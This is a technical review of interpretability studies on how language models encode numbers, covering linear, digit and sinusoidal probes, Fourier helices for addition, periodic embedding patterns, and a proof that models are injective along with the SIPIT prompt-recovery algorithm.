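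Zhu and colleagues considered whether the encoding might be nonlinear or imprecise. To test for nonlinearity, they trained probes with a hidden layer of 256 units, which showed no clear advantage over the linear ones. They concluded that the models encode numbers linearly, or nearly so. This comparison is weak evidence, because a small neural network can fail to decode a number that its input encodes, as the one Wallace and colleagues trained on a perfect logarithm did. Later studies obtained much better results by probing for other kinds of structure. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) probed for digits. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues built a probe for wave-like patterns that decodes numbers from input embeddings almost perfectly.

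Rough estimates can still be better than the model's answer. The models' accuracy on addition fell sharply at six digits, and some of their wrong answers were far from the true sum. Zhu and colleagues added the probe's estimates of $a$ and $b$. The result was never exact enough to replace a correct answer, but its largest relative error was much smaller than that of the models' answers, except in the late layers of the LLaMA-2 models. The activations therefore contained a usable estimate of both inputs even in problems where the model's calculation was far off.

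### How the estimates change with depth

Zhu and colleagues plotted predicted against true values of $a$ at three of LLaMA-2-7B's 32 layers. At layer 0, the predictions form horizontal bands, one for each number length, so the probe gives similar estimates for numbers such as 1,200 and 8,700. At layer 10, they lie close to the true values over the whole range. At layer 30, they still follow the true values but scatter more widely.

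From this, Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the model first estimates a number from its length and then refines the estimate. Alternatively, the model may just need several layers to bring the digits together. Layer 0 is the first transformer block, so attention has had one chance to copy information from the earlier digits to the last one. Busigin and Pinter found that words split into six pieces took until Layer 6 to join, and a ten-digit number has more pieces. In that case, the bands would appear because information about length reaches the last digit before the digits themselves do, without the model making any estimate.

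Each digit enters LLaMA-2 as a separate token, so the earliest layers hold a perfect copy of the number across all the digit positions. At the last digit's position alone, a later layer holds a better copy. Early layers therefore preserve numbers best only in the sense that the digits are still separate and intact.

The decline in late layers varies between models. In the second version, Zhu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B kept its precision in deep layers while both LLaMA-2 models lost some. The two LLaMA-2 models had almost identical curves, so nearly doubling the number of parameters made no visible difference. Since Mistral-7B is also better at arithmetic, they suggest that precise encoding and mathematical ability are related, though three models are too few to establish this. A probe also cannot show whether late layers erase the number or only add information that makes it harder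 to read.

The published version includes an experiment in which number length cannot help the probe. Zhu and colleagues took eight-digit numbers and probed at every digit for the value of the part read so far, such as 12 at the second digit of 12345678 and 123 at the third, so all targets at a given digit are equally long. As the part grew longer, correlation, R-squared and mean squared error remained stable, but the share of estimates within 1% fell considerably, with the smallest drop in Mistral-7B. Some of the overall decline would occur even if the model kept every digit, because the logarithm of a one-digit number depends on a single digit and a linear probe can learn it exactly.

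### A random number of the same length

To find out how much of the score came from the probe itself, Zhu and colleagues gave each problem a third number, $c$, drawn at random with as many digits as $a$ and $b$ but left out of the prompt. They then trained probes to predict $c$. A probe can still estimate $c$ roughly because it has the same length as $a$, so this control measures what length alone contributes. The probes for $a$ and $b$ had lower mean squared errors than those for $c$ throughout, so they used information beyond length.

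They also probed for $b$ at tokens before it appeared. The errors there were much larger than at later tokens and similar to those for $c$. This is expected, since the model has not yet received $b$ and can infer only its length, from $a$. After $b$ appears, a probe can decode it at any later token, although less accurately at the last one.

A probe that merely memorised numbers would pass this control, as it would the shuffled-label control. That matters here only for the shortest numbers, because nearly all the long numbers in the test set are new to the probe.

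In a check that appears only in the second version, Zhu and colleagues applied probes trained on the original prompts, without retraining, to prompts of the form "$a$ + $b$ =" and "$a$ adds $b$ equals". In LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between the probes' predictions and the first number stayed above 0.8 at most layers but was clearly lower than on the original wording, especially in early layers. At layer 10, the predictions still rose roughly linearly with the true values, but with the wrong slope and intercept. This suggests that a direction that tracks size carries over to new wording to some extent, but without the scale needed to turn it into a number.

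### From "compress" to "encode"

Most of the difference in precision between the versions comes from a change in the measure, although the change of title suggests that the evidence shifted from supporting lossy compression towards supporting faithful encoding.

| | First version | Second version | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaMA-2-7B and 13B | the same and Mistral-7B | the same three |
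| Position of the probes for $a$ and $b$ | end of the prompt | end of the prompt | last digit of each number |
| A prediction counts if | it rounds to the exact number | it rounds to the exact number | it is within 1% |
| Share that counts | below 5% at every layer | below 5% at every layer | below 50% at every layer |
| Usual verb | compress | compress | encode |

To recover a ten-digit number exactly, a probe that predicts logarithms has to get the logarithm right to nine or ten decimal places, which is finer than 32-bit arithmetic can express for a logarithm of that size. The probe therefore could not have recovered long numbers exactly, however precisely the model kept them. But two-digit numbers make up a ninth of the problems, so a score below 5% means that the probe missed more than half of those too.

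The new position also matters because the model is about to write the sum at the end of the prompt, where it may need little information about the inputs. Reading each number at its last digit is a fairer test of whether the model keeps that number.

In the earlier versions, "compress" meant little more than that the model represents a number in its activations. Zhu and colleagues defined lossless compression as a mapping with an inverse, and the published version gives the same condition for encoding. They inferred loss from the probe's errors but never showed that two numbers share an activation. The published version changed "compress" to "encode" in the heading about models compressing numbers linearly, but supported the claim with the same comparison between linear and nonlinear probes. Its discussion still says that the compression may not be lossless.

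The published version adds evidence from the experiment on parts of numbers, the control with $c$, and two kinds of causal intervention. It omits some of the old evidence, including the test with reworded prompts, which had shown the limits of the linear encoding most clearly.

### Pushing the answer up or down

For the interventions, Zhu and colleagues used four-digit problems and Mistral-7B, which solves most of them. In the first experiment, they took the weights $w$ of the probe for the model's answer, scaled them to length 1, and added twice the result to the activation while the model was generating its answer:

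$$h' = h + 2\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

If the model uses this direction to represent the size of its answer, adding the vector should make the answer larger. Any larger number counted as a success. Adding it at layers 14 to 19 together succeeded in 73% of 1,000 problems, far more than a baseline that added the activation's own direction. The best rate with five layers instead of six was 69.8%. Subtracting the vector made answers smaller, with a similar pattern across layers.

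Mistral-7B normally answers 6455 for 2936 + 3519. Adding the vector at layers 14 to 19 changed the answer to 12515. Adding it at layers 0 to 5 produced gibberish, and adding it at layers 25 to 30 changed nothing.

The direction influences the answer, but not by the amount the probe implies. In the 2024 revision, Zhu and colleagues give the length of $w$ at layer 14 as about 10 and that of the activation as about 4. Adding a vector of length 2 along $w$ therefore raises the probe's output by about 20. Because the output is a base-2 logarithm, the answer should have become about a million times larger, but in the example it roughly doubled. When they added just enough of the vector to raise the probe's output by a chosen amount, the model still gave its original answer. The intervention supports a link between this direction and the size of the answer, but does not show that the model reads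 an exact value from it.

### Replacing one digit at a time

The vector experiment concerned only the answer. For the inputs, Zhu and colleagues used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. They ran the model once on a normal problem and once with the first number changed to 9999. Then they repeated the normal run with the activation at one token and layer replaced by its counterpart from the 9999 run. With $o$ for the normal answer, $o'$ for the answer with 9999 and $o^*$ for the answer after patching, they measured the effect as

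$$E = \frac{|o^* - o|}{|o' - o|}.$$

Before layer 14, patching the digits had a large effect and patching the last token of the prompt had little. After layer 20, the effects were reversed, which suggests that the model moves information from the digits to the last token between these layers. Patching the words and punctuation between the numbers and the last token had almost no effect, even though the numbers can be decoded there with a probe.

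Their example for 5678 + 1234, patched at layer 8, shows what each digit contributes:

| Patched digit | Answer | Corresponding sum | Effect $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 | 0.0002 |

The last row is the most informative. In the 9999 run, a probe at the final digit decodes a value near 9999. If the model took the whole number from that position, copying the activation should have moved the answer most of the way to 11233. Instead, the answer rose by 1, as if only the final digit had changed. In this example, the model adds using the separate digits at their own positions, and the value decoded at the last digit has no visible effect on the sum.

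## Digit probes and sinusoidal probes: recovering the exact number

The linear probes for LLaMA-2 gave close estimates but few exact numbers, even on problems the models solved. Either the activations hold only a rough value, or they hold the exact number in a form that a single weighted sum cannot read. Levy and Geva started from the mistakes that models make in arithmetic and found evidence for the second explanation.

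### Wrong answers with one wrong digit

Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last. For example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. GPT-4o rarely failed on short sums, but with 15 numbers its wrong answers were also mostly off by multiples of 10.

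If a model stored each number as a position on a line and added with a little noise, small errors would be the most common. Llama 3 writes any answer up to 999 as one token, so the pattern of errors cannot come from writing the answer digit by digit.

Comparisons gave a similar result. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B for the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit. The model was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. On a noisy number line, 121 and 122 should be much harder to tell apart than 121 and 921.

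These errors are in the model's answers, so a fault in the calculation could produce them even if the model stored its inputs as plain values. Probes directly test how the model stores those inputs.

### Reading 482 as three angles

Levy and Geva trained a separate probe for each digit. The probe's target is a point on a circle. For a digit $t$ in base $b$, the point is

$$\mathrm{circle}_b(t) = \left[\cos(2\pi t/b),\ \sin(2\pi t/b)\right].$$

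A matrix $P$ with two rows, fitted by least squares, maps the activation $h$ to an estimate of this point. The angle of the estimated point, divided by $2\pi/b$, gives the digit. The fitted part of the probe is therefore linear, and only the last step, from two coordinates to an angle, is not. For 482 in base 10, the targets are:

| Digit | Angle | Point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) |
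| 8 | 288° | (0.31, −0.95) |
| 2 | 72° | (0.31, 0.95) |

If the probe for the hundreds digit returned (−0.75, 0.65), the angle would be 139°. Dividing by 36° gives 3.9, which rounds to the correct digit, 4. Neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so the angle can be off by almost 18° without changing the decoded digit.

Levy and Geva ran the numbers up to 2,000 through Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with each number as the whole prompt, and saved the activations at the last token. They fitted the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on the other 200. A prediction counted as correct only if every digit was right. Writing the numbers in other bases also let them check whether base 10 was special. In base 2,000, almost every number is a single digit, so the probe has to recover the whole value from one circle.

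| Base | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 84% | 72% | 98% |
| 9 | 7% | 11% | 8% | 23% |
| 10 | 91% | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| 11 | 8% | 12% | 12% | 29% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

The averages start at layer 3 because accuracy was low before the models had joined the tokens of longer numbers. Linear probes showed similar trends but were less effective. Bases 9 and 11 need up to four digits for these numbers, as base 10 does, so the number of digits does not explain the difference. Base 5 may come second because 5 divides 10, so the last decimal digit determines the last base-5 digit.

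In these models, probes that predicted the whole value recovered almost no exact numbers, while probes that predicted decimal digits recovered more than nine in ten from the same activations, so the lack of precision came from the whole-value probes.

The result is more surprising for Llama 3, which has a single token for 482, than for Mistral, which receives the digits separately. But Llama 3 splits 1482 into 148 and 2, and the probe's training data will have included the token 148 in numbers such as 1483. About half the test numbers are split this way, which makes them easier. Even if the probes got all of those right, they must have averaged about 82% on the single-token numbers.

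### Changing one digit inside the model

Levy and Geva tested whether Llama 3 8B uses these circles by giving it prompts of the form "375 + 0 =". At layer 3, they negated both coordinates of one digit's position on its circle. This moves the digit to the opposite side, which adds 5 and drops any carry. Changing the tens digit of 375 should therefore give 325.

The model answered with exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. A comparable change along a linear direction for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. For each digit, about half the answers were either exact or near misses, such as a changed digit that was off by one. This is only moderately impressive for the hundreds digit, since a random number from 0 to 999 would fall within 100 of the target about 19% of the time, but for the units digit the chance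 of falling within 1 of the target is only 0.3%.

Levy and Geva also made the intervention very strong, multiplying the reversed component by 19, the largest factor they found at which the model still answered with a number. They used a large factor in case the model keeps several representations of the number, and they do not claim that the digit circles are the only one.

### Why several circles can be exact

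Digit circles are close relatives of a more general code, which represents a number $x$ by a cosine and a sine for each of several periods $T$:

$$\cos(2\pi x/T),\quad \sin(2\pi x/T).$$

The angle on each circle gives the remainder of $x$ after division by $T$. With periods of 10, 100 and 1,000, the code for 482 is:

| Period | Remainder | Angle | Angle between neighbouring integers |
|---|---|---|---|
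| 10 | 2 | 72° | 36° |
| 100 | 82 | 295.2° | 3.6° |
| 1,000 | 482 | 173.5° | 0.36° |

The circle of period 1,000 alone can identify any integer from 0 to 999, but only if a decoder measures its angle to within 0.18°. Using the circles of period 100 and 10 as well makes such precision unnecessary. Suppose noise shifts the three readings to 470, 81.3 and 2.1. The second reading is compatible with 381.3, 481.3 and 581.3, among others, and 481.3 is the closest to 470. The third is compatible with 472.1, 482.1 and 492.1, among others, and 482.1 is the closest to 481.3. Rounding gives 482.

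This procedure works whenever all three angles are within 16° of their true values, or 4.4% of a circle. On a straight line from 0 to 999, an error of 4.4% would be 44 units, about ninety times too large to recover the exact number by rounding. Levy and Geva similarly argue that noise of 1% can turn 120 into 121 on a number line but is too small to change any single digit.

A linear probe for the value does badly on this code even without any noise. The value climbs steadily from 0 to 999, and the probe has to build that ramp out of waves. A wave of period $1000/k$ can account for a share of about $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, so the three periods together give

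$$R^2 \approx \frac{6}{\pi^2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{10^2} + \frac{1}{100^2}\right) \approx 0.61.$$

The probe's typical error would be about 179, although the six coordinates determine every number exactly. A researcher who saw only this error might conclude that the model had severely compressed its numbers. If the researcher instead fitted linear probes to the six sines and cosines and combined the angles, they would recover every number correctly.

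Actual number vectors contain more periods and usually a roughly straight component as well, so linear probes on them score well above 0.61.

### The helix that models use for addition

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, showed that pretrained models use waves of this kind to add numbers. MLP layers mainly use slow waves to approximate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly compute its remainders.

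Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the waves with a straight line. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three models that represent every integer from 0 to 99 as one token. In GPT-J, the activations after layer 0 had strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and the direction in which they varied most was roughly straight from 0 to 99. When Kantamneni and Tegmark included numbers up to 360, that direction had a sharp break at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. They modelled the activation for a number $a$ as

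$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top,$$

with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a fitted matrix $C$. A line plus one circle traces a helix, and they use the same name for the version with four circles.

Unlike a probe, the helix fit predicts the activation from the number, so Kantamneni and Tegmark could put the predicted activation into the model. They ran the model on a problem with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix's prediction for $a$, and measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer for $a$. They compared the helix with the true activation, the nine directions in which activations vary most (PCA), and a polynomial in $a$ with as many terms as the helix. The table gives the largest increase at any layer.

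| Task | True activation | PCA | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of $a$ divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, a helix described by nine numbers per activation restored 86% of the full vector's effect. A helix fitted to the integers in random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit an arbitrary set of vectors. Removing the helix from the activation damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

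The last row is the most relevant to whether models keep the numbers they read, because the model only has to repeat $a$. The helix restored 68% of the effect on this task, slightly less than PCA. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the activations may contain structure that the helix misses. A model may copy a number using features it doesn't need for addition.

Circles suit addition because adding numbers means adding their angles. On the circle of period 10, 48 is at 288° and 37 is at 252°. These add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the angle for numbers ending in 5, including the sum, 85. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices of the two numbers to the last token, and that MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix of the sum.

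The circle of period 100 already gives each number below 100 its own position, so the periods 2, 5 and 10 seem redundant. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post about Llama 3.1 8B from the interpretability company Goodfire, suggests that circles with long periods are imprecise and those with short periods separate neighbouring numbers, though it calls the question open. For example, 17 is only 3.6° from 16 and 18 on the circle of period 100, but opposite both on the circle of period 2. Goodfire's researchers could also change the model's answers by moving the sum along all the circles at once, but like Levy and Geva they had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size.

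### A probe built for waves

If number vectors follow a sinusoidal code, a probe designed for that code should recover exact values. Kadlčík and colleagues built one in June 2025 and tested it on the input embeddings of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. Each model has a token for every integer from 0 to 999.

There is only one embedding per integer, which rules out an ordinary classifier. A classifier learns separate weights for each answer, so it would have none for 482 if 482 was missing from the training data. Kadlčík and colleagues solved this by giving the probe a fixed description $s_i$ of every integer $i$, consisting of sines and cosines at many frequencies. For an embedding $e$, the score of the integer $i$ is

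$$\mathrm{score}(i) = (W_{\mathrm{out}}\,s_i)\cdot(W_{\mathrm{in}}\,e),$$

and the answer is the integer with the highest score. Training sets the two matrices. $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ reduces the embedding to 100 coordinates, and $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ translates the descriptions into the same coordinates. Since the sines and cosines of 482 are known in advance, the probe can name 482 without having seen its embedding.

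The study compared four probes:

- a linear one, $w \cdot e + b$, rounded to the nearest integer;
- a logarithmic one, $\exp(w \cdot e + b) - 1$, rounded in the same way;
- the sinusoidal one;
- one with the same design as the sinusoidal probe, but with binary digits as the descriptions.

Kadlčík and colleagues divided the integers into 20 groups and tested each group with probes trained on the other 19. The sinusoidal and binary probes learned to distinguish only the training integers, but in the test they had to choose among all 1,000.

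The sinusoidal probe was the most accurate of the four and was nearly perfect on almost all the models. For Llama 3 1B, it recovered 99.6% of the numbers exactly, failing only on 0, 4, 977 and 999. Accuracy fell to 0 on random vectors and on embeddings shuffled among the integers, so the fixed descriptions cannot produce right answers by themselves.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception, as its embeddings show little of the wave pattern and the sinusoidal probe did poorly on them. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. It could not add so accurately if it confused its inputs, so its embeddings must distinguish the numbers in some way the probe was not built to detect. A poor score from a specialised probe is therefore no better evidence of lossy compression than a poor score from a linear probe.

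Kadlčík and colleagues say that their results contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding that models encode numbers linearly, but the two studies disagree less than this suggests. The sinusoidal probe is also linear in the embedding, but it predicts many sines and cosines instead of a single value. The studies also tested different things. An embedding table has a separate vector for each of 1,000 tokens, whereas LLaMA-2 has to combine separate tokens to represent numbers of up to ten digits. Near-perfect recovery from the table shows that an embedding can encode a number exactly even when a linear probe for its value scores poorly, but it does not show that LLaMA-2 had all ten digits available at one position.

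The probe's few failures may reveal real defects in the embeddings. Kadlčík and colleagues checked how many of the models' arithmetic errors involved a number that the probe misread. The share ranged from 0% to 41%, depending on the model and the task, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often such numbers appear in the problems. For Llama 3 1B, the only misread number among the addition inputs, which ran from 1 to 499, was 4. It appears in about 0.4% of the problems but 4.6% of the errors, so it is about eleven times as common among the errors as among the problems overall. In subtraction, the three misread inputs appear in 0.6% of the problems and 0.4% of the errors, which suggests no connection.

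They then adjusted the four misread embeddings of Llama 3 1B to fit the pattern the probe had found. The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. This is some evidence that the model itself depends on the wave pattern, though the test covers only four numbers.

### All layers and natural text

A number's embedding is the same in every prompt, but its activations also depend on the surrounding text. *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) applied the sinusoidal probe to every layer of six models. This is the October 2025 version of the study, which was later retitled *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*.

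For natural text, they collected mathematical word problems, passages with dates, medical diagnostic codes and recipes. Some numbers are much more common than others in such texts, so they replaced the originals with random integers that the models represent as single tokens. They kept 100 integers out of the training data and fitted a separate probe for each layer. Accuracy was above 90% in most combinations of model and layer and above 70% in all but three. Most of the scores below 80% came from the first and last layers.

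Štefánik and colleagues describe these scores as lower bounds because the probes themselves make errors. If a probe identifies 90% of unseen integers correctly, the errors on the other 10% could come from the model or the probe.

If the probe recovers a number more accurately from a middle layer than from the first, the lower first-layer score must come from a limitation of the probe. In their design, each number is a single random token, so the words before it contain no information about it that attention could bring to its position. Any information about the number in a later activation at that position must have passed through the first layer. This argument does not apply to the last layer, where the model may have discarded the number to predict the next word.

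The later version of the study contains a clear case of probe error. Štefánik and colleagues introduced a revised sinusoidal probe and tried it on the names of months, training on eleven and testing on the twelfth. The previous probe had identified 5 to 10 of the 12 months, depending on the model, while the new one identified all but January in every model. When they reversed the list, it missed December instead. They suspect that the probe cannot represent the first position, whatever word is there.

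The way the models encode numbers also changes little between middle layers. A probe fitted on one middle layer worked well on its neighbours. In three models, probes fitted on all layers but one recovered 95 to 100% of the numbers from the held-out layer when it was a middle layer. Accuracy was again lower for the first and last layers. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that the embeddings spread a number over many waves because that makes tokens easier to tell apart, whereas the middle layers of most models use only a few.

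The training prompts mattered more than the layer. Probes trained on natural text worked about equally well on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts lost much of their accuracy on natural text. The activations on natural text still contained the numbers, since the probes trained on natural text could recover them. Probes trained on a single template, as in the LLaMA-2 study, may therefore learn details of the template along with the number.

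### Periodic patterns without readable digits

Many of these studies also show that number vectors have strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. These waves appear as spikes in a Fourier transform, which measures how much of each period a sequence contains. *Convergent Evolution* finds that such spikes are not evidence that a model has organised its numbers usefully.

The study trained several networks of up to about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text, including a transformer and two recurrent networks, the recent Gated DeltaNet and the older LSTM. It then tested whether linear probes could read the remainders of unseen integers from their embeddings. The scores below are Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. A kappa of 85 for the last digit means an accuracy of about 87%.

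| Source of the number vectors | Odd or even | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | chance | chance |
| Frequency of each number in the text | chance | chance |

All four had spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10, and the LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer. The last row uses no network and represents each integer by how often it occurs in the training text. These frequencies alone produce the spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

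*Convergent Evolution* proves that a wave of period 10 is necessary for a linear probe to read the last digit but not sufficient. The proof uses vectors with a single coordinate,

$$e(n) = A \times (\text{last digit of } n) + B \times (n \text{ without its last digit}).$$

With $A = 5$ and $B = 0.03$, all numbers up to 999 that end in 2 lie between 10 and 13, and those that end in 3 lie between 15 and 18, so a linear classifier can separate them perfectly. With $B = 31$, 482 is at 1,498, 483 at 1,503 and 492 at 1,529. The numbers ending in 2 are scattered along the whole line, and the best linear classifier is right about 11% of the time. The power at period 10 is the same in both cases because it depends only on the averages of the ten groups, not on their spread.

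The second case also shows that vectors can retain the number even when a digit probe fails. With $B = 31$, the formula equals $3.1n$ plus 1.9 times the last digit, which is a number line with a small ripple. Every integer has its own position, and a linear probe for the value would have a typical error of less than 2. Someone relying on the digit probe alone might conclude that the vectors had lost the number, but R-squared for the value would be about 0.99996.

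Further experiments examined what makes the remainders readable. Replacing every number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to how common each number is, left the transformer's spikes in place but reduced its probes to chance. Swapping numbers between documents while keeping their original order lowered kappa for the last digit from 85 to 29. The transformer therefore learns the arrangement largely from which numbers occur near which words. Architecture matters too, since adding residual connections to the LSTM raised its kappa to 85 for odd or even and 39 for the last digit.

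These results weaken the evidence from shared frequencies more than the other evidence for a sinusoidal code. Štefánik and colleagues report that the embeddings of different models share the same 63 strongest frequencies, and take this as a sign that the models have converged on one representation. But models trained on similar text could share those frequencies merely because the same numbers are common in it. The other evidence is stronger because spikes alone would not have let Levy and Geva or Kadlčík and colleagues recover unseen numbers, or let Kantamneni and Tegmark change the models' answers.

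## Recovering the whole prompt from hidden states

When a probe fails to recover a number, either the activation has lost the number or the probe tests for the wrong pattern. A proof about the model could rule out the first explanation without a probe. In October 2025, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues offered such a proof in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They argue that two different prompts practically never give the same activation at the last token, so one activation identifies the entire prompt. Mathematicians call a mapping injective if it never sends two inputs to the same output. This is the property of distinctness, extended from numbers to whole prompts. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) published a version with the same title at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and added tests on models with compressed weights.

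### The theorem and its assumptions

Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the activation after the last layer at the last token of prompt $s$, in a model with parameters $\theta$. Start from random parameters and train for any finite number $T$ of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. The theorem is that, with probability 1,

$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. The argument also covers earlier layers, because the first few layers of a transformer are themselves a transformer. It rests on these assumptions:

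- Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.
- Every component is a real-analytic function of the parameters, which means that around any point a power series gives its exact value. The activation functions GELU and SiLU qualify, while ReLU, which has a kink at zero, does not. All 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use functions that qualify.
- The initial parameters come from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution.
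- Training works with exact real numbers.
- The model adds a learned vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does.

The last assumption excludes Llama, Mistral and Qwen, which encode positions by rotation. Rotation changes how much weight attention gives each token, but not the content it copies from that token. If a prompt is one token repeated, every weighted average of the copies is the same. In a model that uses rotation and splits numbers into digits, the prompts 7, 77 and 777 would therefore have identical activations at their last digit in every layer. This exception is narrow, because a start marker or any other text before the number makes the activations differ, as with "price 7" and "price 77".

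von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, proves that there is no middle ground. At each layer, either almost all parameter settings keep all prompts distinct, or no setting does. Rotation without a start marker is an example of the second case.

### Why random parameters avoid collisions

The squared distance between the last activations of the prompts "price 482" and "price 483" is an analytic function of the model's parameters. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, a polynomial in one variable that is not zero everywhere has finitely many roots, so a random real number has probability 0 of being one of them. With two variables, the zeros form curves, which have no area.

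To rule out that the distance is zero everywhere, the proof needs only one parameter setting where it is nonzero. In Llama 3, "price 482" and "price 483" end in different tokens, so setting all the layer weights to zero leaves only the embeddings, which can differ. In a model that reads digits separately, "price 482" and "price 582" end in the same token, so the proof uses an attention head that copies the first differing digit to the last position. For each pair of prompts, the parameters that give both the same hidden state therefore form a set with zero volume. There are finitely many possible prompts, so the union of these sets also has zero volume, and random parameters give every prompt a different hidden state with probability 1.

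The probability that training moves the parameters into the collision set stays at 0 after any finite number of gradient descent steps. Each step is a smooth map that is locally invertible almost everywhere, so it can stretch or bend a region of parameter space but cannot reduce it to zero volume.

The result also holds for random parameters, so it is not evidence of what a model has learned. An untrained model that cannot add or compare numbers still maps 482 and 483 to different hidden states.

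### Billions of comparisons without a collision

To look for collisions in real models, Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text and a set of Python programs. They compared the last-token activations of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons per model. Although their summary mentions six models, they report results for ten: GPT-2 and Gemma 3 in three sizes each, and the four in the table. No two activations agreed in every coordinate to within about one part in 100,000, the threshold for counting a pair as a collision.

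| Model | Smallest distance, first layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The closest pairs in Llama and Mistral were mostly Python files that differed only in a few line breaks at the end. A random sample of texts will contain few pairs that differ only in one number, so this test provides little evidence about whether hidden states distinguish a prompt containing 482 from the same prompt with 483.

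In a second test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. They ran the same test on GPT-2 Small, whose vocabulary contains 819 of the integers below 1,000, so that run compared about 335,000 pairs of integers after each of the ten prompts.

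They also checked whether the last token keeps information the model does not need for its prediction. They put 10,000 different openings of 50 tokens before the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" in every case, yet no two activations were identical. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two activations was 0.046 in the first layer and 6.2 in the last. So the activation at the end of "price 482, quantity 37" plausibly still depends on the price.

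### How SIPIT rebuilds a prompt

Distinct activations determine the prompt, but someone still has to find it. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm for this called SIPIT. It needs the activations at every token position in one layer, together with the model's weights up to that layer. If the hidden prompt is "price 482" and the model reads digits separately, SIPIT works like this:

1. Run the model on a candidate for the first token and compare the result with the first saved activation. Try other candidates until one matches within a small tolerance. The match is "price".
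2. Keep "price", append candidates for the second token, and compare each result with the second saved activation. The match is 4.
3. Repeat with "price 4", which gives 8, and with "price 48", which gives 2.

This works because later tokens cannot affect an earlier activation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the four positions need at most 128,000 tests. SIPIT usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to test. It feeds the model an adjustable vector in place of the unknown embedding, moves that vector to bring the predicted activation closer to the saved one, and tests the tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the vector.

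On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every token but took 65 minutes. HardPrompts, an earlier gradient-based method that Nikolaou and colleagues adapted for comparison, took 102 minutes and recovered none. They also ran SIPIT on 50 prompts of 10 tokens with two larger models whose weights they had compressed to 4 bits. It again made no errors and took 112 seconds per prompt for Mistral-7B and 549 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has a vocabulary four times as large. In both models it tested only about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

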